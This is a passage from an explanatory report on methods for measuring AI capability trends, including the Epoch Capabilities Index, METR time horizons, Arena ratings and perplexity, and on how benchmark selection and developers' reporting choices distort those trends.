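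Anthropic fitted two lines to the models that had set a new high among its own releases, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried a break point at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The ratio stayed fairly stable when groups of benchmarks or models were removed, but changing the break point could more than double it.

A range this wide is expected when the later line is based on two or three models. If the earlier trend is 15 points a year, it predicts a gain of 2.5 points between two models released two months apart. A measured gain of 5 points would double the slope, and a gain of 7.5 would triple it. An error of 2.5 points in the last model's score is therefore enough to change the ratio from 2 to 3. Errors of that size are normal in such indices. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro is almost 7 points wide, even though the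 model is well tested.

Mythos Preview's score is less certain than most because many of the benchmarks, more than half, are too easy for it. The estimate of its capability therefore depends heavily on scores near the top of the scale, where the worked example was most fragile. Anthropic considers benchmark selection the greatest uncertainty. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. A developer is also likely to improve most on the tests it watches, which would make the slope steeper than on tests chosen by someone else.

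The slope matters for Anthropic's safety policy if AI caused the acceleration, but the index can't show what caused it. Anthropic concluded from other evidence that AI did not. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had made them without much help from AI. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because research also depends on computing power. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits they are the hardest to substantiate in public.

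The steeper line seems to have held as of September 2026, although one more model could easily have made it less steep. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 was right on the trend of the Mythos era. This makes it less likely that Mythos Preview's position was a measurement fluke. But both scores come from the same index with much the same benchmarks, so any bias in how the benchmarks were selected would affect both.

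### One ability or several

A single number can describe a model only if models that are good at one kind of task are also good at the others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks on the same kind of task and 0.68 for those on different kinds, although the two figures are swapped in Epoch's notes on the analysis. On this evidence, one factor accounts for much of what the tests measure.

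The benchmarks correlate partly because models have improved over time. GPT-2 does worse than a 2025 model on practically everything, so any two benchmarks that include both will rank them the same way. Epoch points this out and adds that benchmarks covering only recent models may disagree more. One number may be a good summary of a six-year trend, but it leaves out more when used to compare this autumn's models.

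A single scale leaves out differences in what models are good at, and these appear as errors in the fit. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed much the same data and found a second factor besides general capability. This factor, which he called "Claudiness," combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

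When an index combines two abilities, a change in the mix of tests can create a false acceleration. Suppose the index were a simple average of coding and mathematics, and models gained 10 points a year in coding and 5 in mathematics. With equal weights, the index would rise by 7.5 points a year. If new coding benchmarks raised the weight of coding to 80%, it would rise by 9. Progress would seem to have sped up by a fifth, although neither skill was improving any faster. Such a shift is realistic because the older tests in the ECI mostly consist of questions, while many recent additions, such as Terminal-Bench and the Remote Labor Index, require an agent to complete a task.

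A model with two abilities would replace the formula with:

score = σ(α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ − D)

Each benchmark then has two slopes that show how much it depends on each ability. With two abilities, the scale can show that one AI model is better at coding but worse at mathematics than another, which a single number cannot show. But adding abilities requires more data. The original fit had 253 free values for 1,324 scores, or about five scores per value. With four abilities, there would be about 900 values and fewer than two scores per value. Many different sets of abilities would then explain the scores equally well, so researchers would have to add assumptions to choose between them, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the last.

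Epoch AI takes a simpler approach, publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To get a score in a field, a model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two of its benchmarks, which excludes results from the flat ends of the curve. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Because Epoch puts every field on the scale of the general index, readers can use these scores to find models that are unusually good at mathematics, but not to tell whether AI as a whole is improving faster in mathematics than in coding.

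### Choosing benchmarks, scores and settings

To test how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks, the researchers refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any single benchmark, but random dropping can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as one toward tasks that are easy to grade.

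The paper also looked for signs that developers tune their models to popular tests. It compared benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported with those that none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison used only about ten benchmarks on each side, too few to rule out an effect of this size. It also averaged over all the models, so it didn't test whether the advantage grows over time, which would distort a trend.

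Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report unflattering results too. Of the 59 benchmarks on Epoch AI's current list, 14 rely on developers' reports, and all but one of those date from 2022 or earlier. The early part of the scale therefore depends much more on developers' own scores than the recent part does.

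Inflated scores distort the distances between models only when the inflation differs from model to model. If every developer's score on an old test is too high by the same amount in log-odds, the fit estimates a lower difficulty for the test, and the distances don't change. In the worked example, raising both scores on test A by 0.5 log-odds leaves the gap between the old and middle models at 2.20. But if developers had become better at presenting their results by the time of the middle model, its lead over the old one would be too large, and the new model's lead over the old one would be too large by the same amount.

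For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses a model's best result across settings, such as levels of thinking effort. In an earlier dataset in which Epoch AI scored the settings separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with it. At 15.5 points a year, that gap equals more than three months of progress. Models from 2023 had no such setting, so part of the speed-up since 2024 comes from models using more computation to answer.

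### Scores that change after publication

Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a new result can change a model's place on the scale even if nobody has retested that model. Comparing two of its datasets shows by how much. One covers models up to September 2025, and the other, from the analysis of the 2024 speed-up, covers models up to December.

| Model | Earlier fit | Later fit |
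|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 140.4 |
| o3, high effort | 144.3 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.7 | 125.8 |
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 94.5 |

Kimi K2 rose by 5.5 points, equivalent to about four months of progress. Not all of these changes come from new data, because the two fits also seem to treat a model's settings differently. A chart that uses each model's ECI from the day of its release therefore mixes several scales. Taking all the values from one fit avoids this, and recording the date of that fit shows which scale the chart uses.

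Rankings change less. When Epoch AI added older models for its analysis of the speed-up, the largest change in rank was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd.

The inputs also change, and Epoch AI's list now includes METR's time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did not include them in its fit and found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This supported the index because the two measures came from different tests. Epoch AI also cites a 40% speed-up in METR's data in October 2024 as consistent with its own finding. Such agreement is weaker evidence now that the ECI includes time horizons. The effect is probably small, since they are only one of 59 benchmarks, but anyone using METR's results to check the ECI should first remove them from it.

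### Composites that start again

The Artificial Analysis index instead averages the scores on a small set of current benchmarks and replaces those that have become too easy. It has had three named versions and several unannounced changes of scale.

Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 40% on the three tests in an index, for an average of 70%. If the publisher replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 10%, its average falls to 43%, although the model has not changed. A later model that averages 60% on the new version would seem worse than a model that averaged 70% on the old version, although it is probably better.

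Within a single version, though, a model's average depends only on its own results, so unlike an ECI score, it doesn't change when another developer releases a model. Readers can also see exactly what goes into it. An average works for ranking current models, but measuring a trend requires running old models on the new version, as datamager did with successive editions. This again creates a link with all the weaknesses of the worked example.

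Composites can disagree about the order of current models. Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by a software vendor, reports that the two models tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in October's *Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI that month, while Fable 5.1 was lower, at 166. The indexes average different tests, and the top models are close enough for the choice of tests to decide their order, so neither index is wrong.

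### A check against real work

Most checks of the index so far compare it with other benchmarks, but Epoch has also compared it with how well models do its own staff's work. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, although the ECI ranked Astra higher.

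The November results showed the opposite mismatch. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI. Those two had roughly equal ECI scores, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

With so few tasks, some of that gap could be due to chance. If a model's results typically vary by 20 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 6 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 8.5 points. A 17-point gap is twice that, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Two models with the same ECI can therefore differ a good deal in how useful they are for a particular job.

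Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons why benchmarks diverge from work. Benchmark makers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train for those tasks, and the difficulty is set to separate new models from older ones rather than from people. The first two could affect the trend in scores as well as their level. If models improve fastest on tasks that a program can grade, an index made mostly of such tasks will rise faster than performance on tasks that need a human judge.

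The study doesn't yet show whether this happens, because it covers only recent models. Between the two rounds, the Claude line rose from 65% to 82% while its ECI rose from 166 to 174, but OpenAI's line stayed at 65%. This comparison is valid only if the tasks and grading didn't change. A proper test would use the same tasks for models from 2024 and 2025, with graders who don't know which model wrote each answer.

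## Scales tied to working time, calendar time, human votes and text prediction

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every scale of AI capability has some version of this problem. Judging whether one new model is a bigger advance than another requires a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. Lewis holds that no such unit exists for AI. Researchers have tried to get around this by using units from outside the tests, such as hours of human work and calendar months.

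### Task length as difficulty

The best-known borrowed unit is METR's time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. In its current procedure, an agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results:

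P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the human time at which P is one half. This is the formula from item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Unlike in the usual version, the difficulty comes from timing people, so adding a new model to the chart can't change it.

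If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks. That fits the original paper, in which 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. But in a January note, METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon isn't really a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so success on long tasks affects its shape at the short end. Suppose the agent improves only on very long tasks, and the best-fitting curve now has an h of 150 minutes and a β of 0.6. The 80% horizon falls from 24 minutes to 15, even though the agent does as well as before on every short task.

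Length also explains only part of why a task is hard for a model. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range close to its horizon at the time. It never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic scale against release dates and reports its doubling time, which treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption by refitting the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If the horizon doubled at the same rate before and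 after it reached 30 minutes, the models were improving faster afterward.

### The same models on a revised suite

In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite with version 1.1, and the change shows how much a model's horizon depends on the tasks used to estimate it. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

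| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes the trend steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, about 29 months apart, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old suite, doubling every 6.2 months, and 61-fold on the new suite, doubling every 4.9 months.

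METR's fitted trends moved in the same way. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The original finding of a doubling about every seven months since 2019 seems to hold, at 196 days in both versions. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the new trend line reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR didn't rerun those models, which would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

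METR changed its testing software at the same time. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals are much wider than these differences, and METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the revision. METR had also run an early GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the model. That run gives the new scale one of its few reference points from 2023.

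### Past the longest tasks

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the tasks used to measure it have a limited range of lengths. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 would take a person eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of these, few failures are left for estimating the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and the estimate depends increasingly on how the curve continues beyond the data.

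Claude Opus 4.6 reached that stage in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, so Opus 4.6's could be barely longer or about 13 times as long. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

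Choices in the analysis also matter more for models with the longest horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

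*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar failure in a suite of tasks that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that these horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028. In September, GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the tasks, so they could only place its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. Even the low end of that range exceeds the forecast, so it is safe to say that models improved faster than expected, but the range is too wide to show by how much.

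METR published a larger update on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

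That rate is about twice as fast as the doubling every seven months in METR's original paper, but the two figures differ in both period and test suite. The seven-month figure covers 2019 to 2025 on the first suite. Progress had already been faster since 2023, and the move to version 1.1 shortened the doubling time for that period by another month. A comparison meant to show acceleration should take both figures from the same suite.

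The new material also includes work that is hard to check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work-week horizon therefore doesn't extend to tasks like these, and how fast models are improving on them is not yet known.

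### Whose hours

METR measures how long tasks take people who have, on average, about five years of relevant experience. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know the field but not the particular project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. It believes its times probably overstate how long an expert would take. Someone who already knows the code might finish a two-hour task in 30 minutes.

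Such an error may not affect the trend. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) confirmed this with METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change all horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, and counting those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

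An error that grows with task length is more damaging. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Suppose its times are right for 5-minute tasks but 50% too long for 5-hour ones. If a series of models seems to have progressed from 5-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, a 60-fold gain, it has really progressed to tasks of 3 hours and 20 minutes, a 40-fold gain. The true doubling time is then 11% longer than the measured one. ErnestScribbler describes a related bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its times for those tasks would be too short, which would make the true doubling time shorter than the measured one.

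The amount of work a person can do in an hour may also change, as programmers increasingly work with AI assistants. If METR timed its tasks again with people who used these assistants, and they finished in half the time, every horizon would halve without any change in the models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader objection, comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

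Part of this gap comes from Naam's extrapolation from Epoch Capabilities Index scores. In the original paper, the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra and its 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, its 80% horizon is about 8 hours. That is still 40 times OpenAI's figure, and close to the ratio of 33 that Naam gets by matching individual models.

The choice of 80% also matters. Real work includes tasks that no agent can finish, for example because it lacks access to a system. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.86, its 80% horizon would then be 25 times shorter than its 50% horizon on the feasible tasks, instead of five times. The impossible tasks hardly affect a 50% horizon. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed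 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be roughly two or three hours, which is far closer to METR's than 12 minutes is.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain this, because it lowers the horizon without changing its growth rate. Four months is a short period, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them. Still, this comparison is the part of Naam's case that deserves the most attention, because it bears directly on whether METR's trend holds for work outside its suite.

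### How many months behind

Calendar time provides a different unit. To find how far one group of models lags behind another, an analyst takes the follower's current score and looks up when a leading model first reached it. In this constructed example, the leader had first scored 50% in January 2025:

| | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 85% | 95% |
| Following model | 50% | 85% |
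| Gap in points | 35 | 10 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.73 | 1.21 |
| Lag | 6 months | 6 months |

The follower has closed more than two thirds of the gap in points, less than a third in log-odds and none in months. Of these measures, only the lag in months doesn't depend on the scale, because to find it you just need to know whether one score is at least as high as another. The lag stays at six months under any change of scale that keeps the scores in order, such as squaring them, converting them to log-odds or stretching the top of the range.

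Gaps in points, however, can't be compared directly when the scale changes. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best models with downloadable weights at 54 on the firm's index, 6 points behind GPT-5.5 at 60. By September, two newer and stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both scored only 53, presumably because the firm had changed the scale. A 6-point gap that autumn would therefore not represent the same difference between models as the 6-point gap in April.

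Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) instead used the firm's scores to calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the lag at six to seven months.

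The two estimates cover different skills, and Epoch's appeared a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they don't show that the gap halved between October and December. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from that model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test by more than 9 points, so its lag in cybersecurity may well be longer than three months.

Earlier estimates are even harder to combine into a trend, because a claim that the lag is shrinking needs the same definition and the same tests throughout. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that a new Moonshot model had reduced the lag from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five, but did not specify whether this was the lag of open models behind closed ones or of Chinese models behind American ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)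 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

The unit also has limited resolution. If the leading score rises by 15.5 points a year, as on the Epoch index since 2024, an error of 2 points in the follower's score shifts the lag by a month and a half, which is half of a three-month lag. The same error shifts the lag further when the leading score is rising more slowly. Since the leader's record rises in steps, a slightly higher score can also take the follower past one release and shorten the lag by several months.

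The lag between models also depends on the date to which it is counted. Suppose an open model is released on March 1 with a score that a closed model first reached on January 1. Open models are then two months behind. If no better open model has come out by June 1, they are five months behind. An analyst can count to the later model's release or to the present day, but has to use the same method each time.

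Differences in how much test-like material models trained on also distort the measured lag between them. Followers that trained on more of it than the leaders seem closer than they are.

A lag also doesn't measure how fast the leaders are improving. If followers always match the leaders' scores six months later, the lag is six months whether the leaders gain 5 points a year or 50. A lag can support the claim that one group is catching up with another, but not that AI as a whole is speeding up.

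### Ratings from votes

On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which works like the Elo system in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes. A model rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins 64% of them, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91%. The formula has the same form as the one in item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty.

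Arena avoids two of the problems of fixed benchmarks. It has no answer key that could be wrong, and its scale has no maximum, because a better model can always beat the current leader. In practice, however, if voters can't tell which of two excellent answers is right, they split their votes evenly, and the ratings stop rising even if the models keep improving.

As on the Epoch index, only differences between ratings are meaningful. A rating of 1,400 describes a model's standing relative to the other models that voters compared it with. Ideally, the distance between two models would not depend on which other models were on the site, but that requires one quality to decide every contest. If some models win on style and others on accuracy, a model's rating depends on how many opponents of each kind it meets.

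The prompts affect the ratings too. Suppose models A and B are equally good on easy prompts, but B wins 80% of the votes on hard ones. If a fifth of prompts are hard, B wins 56% of the votes overall and leads by 42 points. If voters later bring harder problems and half the prompts are hard, B wins 65% and leads by 108 points, even though neither model has changed. A chart of the best rating since 2023 therefore partly reflects changes in the mix of prompts.

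Voters' tastes also vary. Arena's operators found that longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win, and introduced ratings that adjust for this. The adjusted ratings reflect the content of answers better but can't be compared with the unadjusted ones. To hold tastes and prompts constant, Arena would have to keep old models on the site and collect new votes on them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 205 of 243 public models on Arena had stopped receiving votes without notice. Those models' ratings therefore reflect the prompts and voters' preferences of an earlier period. The paper's main criticism, though, was that some developers could privately test many versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best one's result. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

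If the ratings of 27 equally good variants each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The paper also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

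Arena's operators replied that any developer can submit more models, so testing more variants than a competitor is not unfair treatment. They also argued that published ratings include votes cast after a model's release, and that the ArenaHard result is weak evidence about the site itself because a language model judges that benchmark in place of voters.

The point about fresh votes does weaken the 20-point example, because an advantage gained by luck in private testing fades as new votes arrive. But if the variants really differ, a developer who picks the one voters like best gets a lasting advantage on Arena, which may not carry over to anything else. The objection about ArenaHard is fair, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be with human voters. For trends, the more serious worry is that such tuning probably became more common as the site became more important to developers.

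### Predicting text

Language models learn by predicting text, and perplexity measures how well they do it. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(average of ln p over the N tokens))

If a model gives the four words of "It rained all day" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the probability of the whole sentence is their product, 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.8. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 would mean perfect prediction.

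The measure needs no answer key, and a single page of text provides hundreds of predictions. It also changes smoothly, so it can show small improvements that a benchmark of hard problems would miss. But models split text into tokens in different ways. If another model gives the same sentence the same probability of 1/256 but splits it into six tokens, its perplexity is the sixth root of 256, or about 2.5, so it looks better even though it predicts the sentence equally well. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the total number of bits by the number of characters. Both models then score 8/17, or about 0.47 bits per character.

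The choice of text is a harder problem. One model may have lower perplexity on computer code and another on poetry, so changing the mixture of the two can reverse the models' order. The date of the text also affects the comparison. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a news article from 2026 belong to names that became known that year. A model from 2024 gives each of these tokens a probability of 1/4,096, while a newer model gives each 1/8. Both models give every other token a probability of 1/8. The older model's perplexity is about 10.9 and the newer one's is 8, entirely because of the names.

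Old text favors whichever model has memorized it, which is a form of contamination. Text written after both models finished training is fairer, but it still disadvantages the older model, whose training ended longer before the events described. Evaluators would have to collect new text for each comparison and run the old models on it again, as with any benchmark that replaces its items.

Even on ideal text, perplexity has an unknown floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable. No model can guess a stranger's telephone number, for example. A fall from 8 to 7 removes half of the avoidable perplexity if the floor is 6, but only a sixth if the floor is 2.

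These details matter more now that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity to set limits on AI. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web (November 2026), reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, and that using it was the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

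Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that a limit based on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity, one from before the spread of reasoning models and one from after, could differ enormously in what they can do, yet a chart of perplexity would show no progress between them.

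Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look weaker than it is, and could do this with little effort by flattening the model's predictions. If the model gives the right next word a probability of 90%, the developer can lower that to 60%. The perplexity on that word rises from 1.11 to 1.67, but the model still ranks the same word first.

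## What published results show about trends in capability and safety

Most public trend lines depend on scores that developers chose to publish, often in the announcement of a new model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that 11 leading developers mentioned a total of 231 benchmarks in such announcements during 2025, across 139 releases.

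Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Only about 17 appeared in the announcements of six or more developers. The most common benchmark, the US mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements the researchers analyzed, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%.

These announcements give no trend for 89 of the 231 benchmarks, because each of those appears in only one release. Long series are rarer than short ones, since 71.9% of the benchmarks came out in 2023 or later and at most 65 could have appeared in a 2022 announcement.

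The study covers only one year, so it can't show how many series continue from year to year. It also leaves out system cards, the technical documents developers publish with their models, which often contain more results. The public record is therefore somewhat better than these figures suggest, especially for comparing successive models from one developer.

Two announcements that name the same benchmark may also refer to different tests. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, but some announcements didn't give the edition, so Baack and colleagues inferred it from release dates and footnotes. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, so a "reasoning" trend based on developers' own labels could include coding scores from some companies and not others.

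The few widely used benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, can be used to track published scores over a year or two. Even these are used more for some groups of models than for others. GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among Western developers but ranked eighth among Chinese developers. MMLU ranked first in popularity for fully open-source models and 35th for closed ones.

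### Tests that start where models fail

Benchmark makers usually look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that models already pass can't show how they differ. Developers then stop reporting a test when scores get too high. Anthropic, for example, left some automated research tasks out of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview because they no longer separated recent models. Published scores on a benchmark therefore start low, rise, and then stop appearing.

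The starting score affects how fast progress seems to be. In this constructed example, models gain one unit of log-odds a year on both tests:

| Year | Test that models mostly fail | Gain | Test that models half pass | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | | 50% | |
| 2 | 13% | 8 | 73% | 23 |
| 3 | 28% | 15 | 88% | 15 |
| 4 | 51% | 23 | 95% | 7 |

Progress appears to speed up on the first test and slow down on the second, although it is equally steady on both. Benchmark makers mostly release tests of the first kind, so charts of new benchmarks tend to show acceleration in their early years. Converting the scores to log-odds removes this effect.

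Log-odds don't help when a benchmark's makers have used a particular model to choose the questions. Suppose they try 1,000 draft questions once each on model A. It always solves 200, never solves another 400, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 400. They discard every question it solved, which leaves 600 questions and a score of zero for A. If A takes the finished test, it will solve about 100 of the 600, or 17%, because it failed some of them by chance the first time. A chart that puts A at 0% and an equally able model B at 17% shows progress that didn't happen. Running A again on the finished test corrects the comparison.

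### Results that developers choose to show

Suppose a new model is 5 points better than its predecessor on each of ten tests, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 4 points. If the developer announces only the four largest gains, they will average about 8.6 points. The developer reports each score accurately, but the selection favors tests where chance raised the new model's score or lowered the old one's. If the developer does this for four releases, measuring both models again each time, the announced gains add up to about 34 points, while the real improvement is 20.

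This selection can also make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. With 40 tests to choose from instead of ten, the four largest gains average about 12 points, although the real gain is still 5. Developers do have many benchmarks to choose from, given the count of 231.

A developer can also choose to report the tests on which its model improved most. The gains are then correct for those tests but are weak evidence of improvement on others. This is more of a concern when the developer also made the test. OpenAI's 2025 announcements included ten benchmarks it had created. Developers could largely prevent both kinds of selection by publishing results, including disappointing ones, on the same tests for every model.

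### Restated scores

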